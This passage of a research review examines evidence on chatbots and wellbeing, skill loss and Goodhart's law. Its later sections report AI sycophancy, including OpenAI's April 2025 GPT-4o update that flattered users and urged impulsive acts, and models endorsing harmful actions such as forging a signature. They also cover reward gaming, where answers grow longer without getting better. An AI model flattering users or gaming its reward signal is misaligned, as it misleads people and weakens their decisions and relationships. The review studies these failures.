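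*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, and detected no significant effect of any condition on these outcomes.

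People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people use it, such as an hour or five minutes a day.

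### Apps designed to improve wellbeing

The most favourable results come from apps designed to make people feel better. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested one called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. The app asks users how they feel, discusses it with them through a chatbot, and suggests something to do, such as paying someone a compliment or walking in nature. Half of its purpose is to get people to do things away from the screen. The researchers randomly assigned students to the app or a waiting list, and asked the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

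By the sixth week, app users reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive affect than students on the waiting list. The reported test statistics imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.54. If we picked one student at random from each group, the app user would have the higher score about 59 per cent of the time. Negative affect, depression, anxiety and stress did not change. An app could therefore increase Peter's pleasant feelings without reducing his worries.

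The app users also scored better on measures of loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. The p-values for these five results were all between 0.03 and 0.05, so each is weak evidence on its own. The results are also not independent, because a student who believes the app is helping may answer every question a little more favourably. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The three researchers who ran the trial at the colleges declared no conflict of interest.

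Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, treats people who already have serious symptoms. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms of all three fell more in people given Therabot than in those on a waiting list, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025).

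Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, Therabot's users had reductions of 51 per cent in depression, 31 per cent in anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns about body image and weight. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. People tend to look for help when they are at their worst, so many would have improved somewhat anyway. If depression had fallen by 20 per cent among people on the waiting list, for example, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be due to the chatbot.

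Studies are more likely to find a benefit when they compare an app with a waiting list. People who are given an app may feel better because someone is taking an interest in them, or may give the answers they think the researchers want, while people on a waiting list know they have been given nothing. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The companion chatbot that did no better than word games might well have seemed to help if it had been compared with a waiting list.

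Even so, these apps differ from a general chatbot in ways that could matter. Flourish prompts users to do things with other people, and psychologists and psychiatrists advised on Therabot's development. Therabot's users also had more room to improve than the healthy adults in most of the other trials. It is reasonable to expect a well-designed treatment to help people with depression even if ten minutes of conversation a day does little for everyone else. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, warned that researchers need to understand and measure the risks of using generative AI in mental health care.

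### Why surveys are more favourable than trials

When researchers ask people directly, the answers are far more positive than most of the trial results. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79 per cent of 1,025 Americans said that AI had a positive overall influence on their lives. The figures were 64 per cent for work and 67 per cent for personal life, and about 4 per cent reported a negative influence in each case. In the report, Poonsiriwong describes the project as a pilot.

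Part of the gap comes from the question's wording, because "influence on your life" covers much more than mood or life satisfaction. If a chatbot saves Peter two hours of paperwork a week, he can truthfully say its influence is positive and still rate his life a 4.

People also can't observe what their lives would have been like without AI. Researchers can estimate this in a trial with a comparison group, but survey respondents have to guess.

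At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether GPT-4o's advice had made them feel better. On a five-point scale, people who had followed its personal advice on health, careers or relationships gave answers about one point higher than people who hadn't. But people who had followed its suggestions about hobbies gave the chatbot just as much credit, so the difference alone doesn't show that the personal advice improved people's lives.

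Memory can widen the gap further. Joan may remember twenty pleasant conversations with the chatbot and conclude that it has made her happier, although she felt no better on the following mornings. Each conversation may have cheered her up for a while, but she would be wrong to take that as a lasting change.

The trials don't show that the survey is wrong. They mostly tested short conversations on subjects the researchers had chosen, with models that companies have since replaced. Most people also use AI for other things, such as writing, studying and dealing with officials, and the benefits of a new qualification or a successful appeal might take a year to affect their life satisfaction. A four-week trial would miss those benefits. The MIT figure is good evidence that most of those surveyed think AI is useful to them, but much weaker evidence that it has made them happier.

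People are also less positive when asked about AI's effect on everyone. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) describes a survey in which majorities of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. Many Americans may think that AI is good for them and bad for other people. They could be right about both, since someone who uses a chatbot to plan a dinner party benefits from it, while a friend who stays at home talking to one may not. But most people can't be exceptions to the general effect, and someone who has gradually stopped calling their friends may not connect this with the chatbot.

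## Does using AI improve people's health, skills and relationships?

People can tell whether a conversation has cheered them up, but they can't feel a disease that a doctor missed, and they may not notice that they never learned a method because a chatbot applied it for them. Researchers studying health, skills and relationships therefore need exams, medical records and counts of the people users meet. They can compare these with what users believe has happened.

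### Learning maths with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised maths problems in class and then sat an exam without AI. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning, such as giving teacher-written hints instead of the answer. A third group practised without AI. Both tools ran on GPT-4 and covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades.

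*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the main results for each group compared with the pupils who never had AI.

| Tool | Practice marks, with AI | Exam marks, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127 per cent higher | About the same |

If pupils without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam (an invented figure), those with GPT Base would average about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, which they took without the chatbot. Its help raised their practice marks enough to hide a fall in how well they could do alone. The researchers think these pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and so practised less of the thinking that the exam required.

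When the researchers asked them afterwards, pupils who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results, although it had not. This is an easy mistake to make, since they had just got many more problems right.

GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, but its pupils more than doubled their practice marks and then did only about as well in the exam as pupils who had no AI. A company that judged the tutor by practice marks would have overestimated how much it helped pupils learn.

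How much a fall in S matters depends on why knowledge is good. The capability approach values what people are really able to do, and a short-sighted person with glasses is able to see. A pupil who will always have a chatbot could likewise argue that their real ability is S + A. A list theorist who counts knowledge as good in itself will look at S, because getting a chatbot to do algebra doesn't mean a pupil understands it. Someone who cares only about results also has a reason to look at S. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on these tools as a crutch may not build the skills they need to use them effectively. A pupil who knows no algebra can't tell when the chatbot has made a mistake.

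Models newer than GPT-4 may explain better, but they also solve more school problems correctly, which makes it easier for pupils who want to avoid thinking to do so. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper described by FutureEd, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work of learning. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, worries that this "cognitive surrender" could extend from maths word problems to writing and science. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and it doesn't establish how much students lose.

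### Losing a skill

The pupils were learning something new. Experienced professionals already have the skill, but they might lose it if software does part of the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the video. In numerous trials endoscopists found more adenomas while using such software, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). To find out what happens when the software is off, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI in Poland, comparing those from before the software came into routine use with those from the months afterwards.

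Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, which is six fewer patients in every 100 examined without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

A change in the patients could produce the same pattern, since adenomas are more common in men and in people over 60. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.73 times their earlier level:

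(0.224 / 0.776) / (0.284 / 0.716) ≈ 0.73

Adjusting for patients' age and sex made the fall slightly larger, giving a ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

Other things may have changed over the same months, such as how busy the endoscopists were. Scimex notes that the researchers pointed out the limits of an observational study. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and suspects that overreliance on AI is part of the explanation. To test this, researchers could randomly choose which hospitals introduce the software first and compare unaided examinations across all of them. The software recognises images, so the size of the effect may differ for a lawyer or programmer who uses a chatbot.

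Even if the software did cause the fall, patients might benefit overall. Let s be the share of examinations that use AI, g the gain in the detection rate when it is on, and L the loss when it is off. Then

overall change = s·g − (1 − s)·L

L is 6 percentage points. If g is also 6, an illustrative value, patients as a group benefit only if endoscopists use the software in more than half of examinations. In a hospital that always uses it, the lost skill harms patients only if the software fails or an endoscopist moves to a clinic without it.

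### Fewer mistakes in the clinic

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a test of a language model in ordinary medical practice at Penda Health, which runs 24-hour primary and urgent care clinics across Nairobi. Penda's first decision-support software used fixed decision trees, which gave reminders about some common conditions but could not handle the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early assistant based on a language model. The quality of care improved in some ways, but the company still had to work out how to intervene at important decisions without showing so many warnings that clinicians would ignore them all.

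The resulting tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible errors, and the clinician decides what to do. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors then looked for mistakes in a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. If clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in 10 visits out of 100, those with it would make one in between 8 and 9.

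Patients' own reports of their health afterwards did not differ by a statistically significant amount between those whose clinicians used the tool and those whose clinicians did not. Fewer errors should improve patients' health, though many patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. All the clinicians who used the tool said it had improved the care they gave, and three-quarters said the improvement was substantial. OpenAI made the model and so had an interest in a good result, which makes independent replication very valuable.

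The study is good evidence that a language model can catch a trained clinician's mistakes, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone like Joan asks a chatbot at home whether her swollen ankles matter. The Kenyan tool worked from notes by someone who had examined the patient and knew what to write down. Joan may not mention that she gets breathless on the stairs, because she doesn't know it has anything to do with her ankles.

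Penda's clinicians could also lose skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. A clinician who expects a warning about every wrong dose may check doses less carefully. Comparing errors while the tool is on cannot measure this loss, just as the Turkish pupils' practice marks could not measure what they had failed to learn.

### Two weeks without AI

Most trials of AI and relationships give people a chatbot and observe the effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it. From May to July 2026, they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

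About 84 per cent of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Fourteen days without AI compared with one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
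| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Emotional state and general wellbeing | No significant difference |

The effect on loneliness is small. A randomly chosen person who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 per cent of the time. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues also chose a sample size meant to detect effects of 0.3 or more. When a study has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to overestimate it.

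Still, several findings are consistent with one another. In daily reports, the gaps between the groups in number of people met and time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Practical requests like these are also a reason to talk to someone, and Zhao and colleagues think AI may displace this contact even when nobody uses it for company.

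This can't be the whole explanation. Only 7.7 per cent of participants' written comments explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI. Slightly more, 9.2 per cent, mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions as a result of spending less time on a device. Giving up some other absorbing website for two weeks might have had the same effect. About 42 per cent reported little or no change in social life.

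Two weeks after the experiment, people in the fourteen-day group were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives, both by 0.18, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the experiment. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

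Dropout is a bigger worry than the small size of the effect. About 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group answered the survey at the end of the intervention, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. If lonelier people dropped out of the fourteen-day group, or less lonely people dropped out of the one-day group, the comparison would be misleading. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, but this corrects for dropout only if they measured what made people leave. About a fifth of those who finished in the fourteen-day group broke the rules at some point, which would tend to make the effect of going without AI look smaller than it is.

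The study excluded anyone who refused to give up AI for $40 a week, so its results don't cover the people who value it most, such as someone who relies on a chatbot to read official letters. Similar working hours also don't mean that people got as much done. Someone who spent a fortnight writing quotes for customers himself instead of using AI might see more of his friends but lose a week's orders.

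### A year with companion chatbots

People who use chatbots for company might lose more human contact, or they might have had little to begin with. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

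People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them intensively a year later, and also to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. Heavier use at the follow-up went with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for how people had been doing at the start. Some of this association ran through time spent with other people. The researchers estimated that part in two steps. One standard deviation more intensive chatbot use went with 0.17 less time with people in person, and one standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that passes through human contact:

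−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That effect is tiny for any one person and makes up only about a quarter of the whole association. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link, because the rest was not statistically significant. But their estimate of the rest, −0.06, was larger than the part that ran through contact. Both parts are only associations, and participants reported their time with other people only at the follow-up, when they also reported their current chatbot use. Somebody whose friends moved away during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot as a result, which would produce the same figures. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for measured differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

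The deactivation trial makes their explanation more plausible, because it changed people's AI use at random and contact moved in the direction they would predict. But that trial removed ChatGPT from people who mostly used it for practical tasks. A randomised trial that took companion chatbots away from people like these would test their explanation more directly, and it could find that some of the loneliest are worse off without them.

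### What Claude users say about their abilities

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers a longer period than most of the trials. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. According to A News, users' life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge did not change significantly, but the average score for their sense of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale.

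A fall of 0.09 is equivalent to one person in eleven dropping by a full point while everyone else stayed the same. Among people aged 18 to 24, the fall was 0.27, equivalent to about one person in four dropping by a point. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) adds that the decline shrank with age, and that from 35 upwards it was small enough to be due to chance. Scores fell most on the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic takes this to mean that people felt their progress slowing, rather than that they had lost abilities.

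The decline may have had nothing to do with Claude. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain it, and those who used Claude more tended, if anything, to feel slightly more capable. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* points out that many young people start a course or a job in September. A new trainee has good reason to feel less capable than a final-year student in March. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it can't say whether non-users' scores also fell.

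Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other weaknesses that the company acknowledges. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and subscribers were overrepresented. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. Only 28 per cent of the original group completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Some of them may have cut down because Claude wasn't helping them, in which case the survey missed some of the most relevant responses. Anthropic, which sells Claude, ran the study itself, and outside researchers have not reviewed it.

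Claude also interviewed 535 of the participants about their skills. About 80 per cent named a skill that they had improved or learned from scratch, and 15 per cent named one that had got worse. Reports of a decline were more common among 18- to 24-year-olds (25 per cent) than among people aged 45 or over (7 per cent). The declining skills included programming, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). About 69 per cent of the new skills involved relying on AI.

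That last number makes the 80 per cent hard to interpret. A person who says they have learned to build websites may mean that they can build one alone, or that they can get Claude to build one. In terms of the school experiment, they may be reporting S + A. According to HuffPost Greece, Anthropic's researchers think many people now count what they can do with AI among their own abilities. They suspect this because people who said that a skill had got worse did not rate their capabilities lower overall.

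Those people did rate their relationships lower, but the survey doesn't show why. Only 4 per cent of participants said AI replaced some human contact, and 48 per cent saw no change in their relationships. But participants in the deactivation trial saw more people after they stopped using AI, a comparison that someone who has never tried going without it can't make.

### When belief and fact agree

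The table sorts the studies by whether what people felt or believed matched what the researchers counted or tested.

| Study | What people felt or believed | What happened | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School experiment, GPT Base | They had not learned less | Lower exam marks | No |
| School experiment, GPT Tutor | They had done better in the exam | About the same marks | No |
| Penda's clinicians | The tool improved their care | Fewer errors | Yes |
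| Two weeks without AI | Less lonely and better supported, but in no better a mood | More contact in person | Partly |
| Character.AI users | Lower wellbeing with heavier use | Less time with people | Yes, but cause unknown |
| Claude users | Slightly less capable, though most named an improved skill | Nobody tested their skills | Unknown |

The colonoscopy study is missing from the table because the published figures concern what endoscopists found, with no measure of how skilled they felt.

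Part of the pattern comes from a difference between loneliness and skill. Loneliness is a feeling about one's contact with other people, so it is likely to change when that contact changes. Skill has no comparable feeling, so people judge it by how their work turns out, and their work turns out well while they are using the AI.

Clinicians at Penda said the tool helped, and it did, but pupils with GPT Tutor said much the same about a tool that hadn't changed their exam marks. The clinicians being right doesn't show that they are better judges than schoolchildren, because if people praise helpful and unhelpful tools alike, their praise will sometimes be correct by luck. To find out whether a skill has grown, somebody has to watch the person work without the AI. Anthropic could have given its 624 participants a short writing or programming task to do alone in March and another in September.

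## What goes wrong when a system optimises a measure of wellbeing?

Anthropic could measure how its users' skills change by having them do a task alone in March and again in September. If the company then trained Claude to raise the marks, they would become worse evidence of skill, because training would favour anything that raised them. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

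*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimising a measure can fail. A high score may be partly luck. A measure that tracks the goal over its usual range may stop tracking it at extreme values. Or someone may find a way to raise the measure without advancing the goal.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Suppose a company tests forty versions of a chatbot by asking users how satisfied they are with their lives, and releases the version with the largest average gain. Each measured gain M is the true gain G plus an error ξ:

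M = G + ξ

Suppose the true gains and the measurement errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The version with the highest measured gain will appear to gain about 0.31 points on average, but its true gain will average only about 0.15, because that version is probably both better and luckier than most.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem regressional Goodhart and point out that every imperfect measure has it. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The company has still done better than if it had picked a version at random, and if it knows how noisy its surveys are, it can correct for the noise by halving its estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, for the same reason.

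How harmless the selection is depends on the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens as the winning score gets higher and higher. When goal and error both follow bell curves, the average true value among cases scoring above a high threshold m is roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be large where the goal is low. In the chatbot example, c is zero and a equals b, so the fraction is one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction above zero. In this case, which they call benign, the measure becomes less and less useful for telling the top versions apart, but choosing high scorers still raises the goal.

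Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a higher winning score means a worse winner. This could happen if versions of a chatbot differed mainly in how much they flattered people, and flattery raised their scores while making their advice worse.

Rare but very large errors in the measure are also dangerous. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the error also tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. In one version, the goal averages 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x². About one case in 400 then scores over 20 on the measure, and the goal averages about 0.0025 in those cases.

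Time spent with a chatbot might follow a similar pattern. Many people who use one for an hour a day may enjoy it, but someone who uses one for fourteen hours a day is more likely to be in trouble than to be proportionately happier.

### Leaving out a good

The relation between a measure and the goal can change when a system moves people far from the conditions in which researchers observed that relation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. It differs from the problem in the forty-version test, where luck is the cause and the relation stays the same.

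Suppose Peter has ten free hours a week and splits them between chatting with an AI (m hours) and seeing friends (f hours). His wellbeing is √m + √f, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the hour before. The system's target is √m alone.

| Hours of chat | Hours with friends | Target, √m | Wellbeing, √m + √f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
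| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving a little time from friends to chat changes Peter's wellbeing, per hour moved, by

1/(2√m) − 1/(2√f)

The first term is what Peter gains from chatting, and the second is what he loses by not seeing friends. The gain is larger until he reaches five hours of chatting and five with friends. At eight hours of chatting, the loss is twice the gain. The target includes only the gain, which is always positive, so the target keeps rising while his wellbeing falls.

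If a company ran a trial in which people went from two hours of chat to three, it would correctly find that they were better off, but the trial would not show whether a ninth hour would harm them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the goods can't all keep increasing. A machine maximises a fixed target that includes only some of the goods.

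If this process settles at some point, every good missing from the target ends up at its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed when the person's overall wellbeing must eventually fall below any given level, however low. This happens if two conditions hold:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one missing good can fall low enough.

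The first condition tends to hold when each good matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it the person already has.

In Peter's case the missing good does fall to its minimum, since he ends up with no time for friends. But time with friends can't go below zero, so his wellbeing can't fall below 3.16. If the missing good were his savings, which can turn into growing debts, his wellbeing might have no lower limit.

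Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only the first two in the target. The total value of the four goods rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair in the target. The designers choose revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure, and community wellbeing is the hardest of the four to measure. A real company is also likely to leave out the goods it finds hardest to measure, and so is least likely to notice when those goods decline.

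The theorem doesn't imply that every engagement target harms people. Companies revise their targets, and few push any of them to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the target in time can prevent the loss. Increasing the goods in the target may also increase the missing ones for a while, as when an app suggests that its user call a friend. But Peter's week has a fixed number of hours, and once he has no idle time left, more time in the app has to replace something else he does.

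### Raising the measure directly

A company could raise its users' average life satisfaction score by asking the question just after a cheerful conversation, without improving anyone's life. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart. The measure and the goal used to move together, but the company has raised the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal.

Training can produce the same result without anyone planning it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a model trained to predict ratings may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If developers then train a chatbot to earn high predicted ratings, its answers will get longer without getting better.

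Other people may also exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people started breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, people who write posts for a feed ranked by clicks can learn which headlines get clicked and write more like them, so the feed gets worse even if nobody changes its formula.

### From clicks to ratings

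If engagement is a poor proxy for wellbeing, a developer can try a closer one, such as users' ratings of the product or their reports of how their lives are going, though each of these has its own weakness.

Engagement is a weak guide to what people would choose on reflection, as with Peter's scrolling at one in the morning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say engagement-based ranking has contributed to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. Engagement would also have been a misleading measure for the people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

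*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, says that the companies making them may have an incentive to maximise engagement rather than flourishing. It describes emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, but treats harms inferred only from companies' incentives as hypotheses that need testing.

Giving engagement even a little weight in a target is risky. A defender of engagement can say that it deserves some weight because nobody benefits from an app they never open. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a proof that rewarding a means even slightly, as if it were an end, can lead to a very bad outcome. In its main example, a machine receives a large reward M for reaching the real goal, then must wait a long time before it can reach the goal again. On the way, it passes through a state that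 is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose the designers mistakenly give it a reward of M/20 for each period it spends in that state. If M is 100 and the machine can reach the goal once in every 1,000 periods, going for the goal averages 0.1 per period, while staying at the step averages about 5, so the best policy under this reward is never to reach the goal.

An app that helps lonely people make friends could have the same fault if its target gave a small credit for each day of use. Someone who makes friends may stop opening the app, so the target would reward keeping people hopeful and still looking.

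Ratings avoid part of this problem because users say what they think of an answer, but they can also fail, as OpenAI found in April 2025. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April and could see by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

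OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A calculation with invented scores shows how this could happen:

| | Main signal | Users' clicks | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering answer | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

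Training favours the honest answer when the weight on clicks is below 0.375 and flattery when it is above. A small change in the weights can therefore change behaviour abruptly.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks may not have been the only cause. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

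Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had also said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, none of them tested for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. People who click thumbs-up on flattery during training will also prefer a flattering model in a trial.

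### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy matters more when people follow the advice as well as enjoy the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 leading models ordinary requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts. When the models took a clear position on a post, they sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions, which included forging a signature.

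The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they chatted for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

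| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated sycophantic advice more highly than critical advice, although it made them less willing to apologise. Among those who wrote to the other person in their dispute, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

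A warm, human tone in the reply didn't change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Many participants described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

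The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people often read "neutral" replies as endorsement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. In the live chat, some participants may have been in the right, and an apology from them would not have been an improvement. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the writers to be at fault, but people may give in more easily when the argument isn't their own.

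*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several points of view and took no side. Its five studies included 3,075 people in total. In the first, 228 people said what they wanted when asking for personal advice. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both.

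In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions. They rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support and recognition, but no higher for information. It was therefore better at providing what people had said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

The third study asked 592 people to think of someone they would normally talk to about their problem. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected that person to take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

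The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on their group. A fourth group had no conversations.

| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic version compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Feeling after each conversation | Better |
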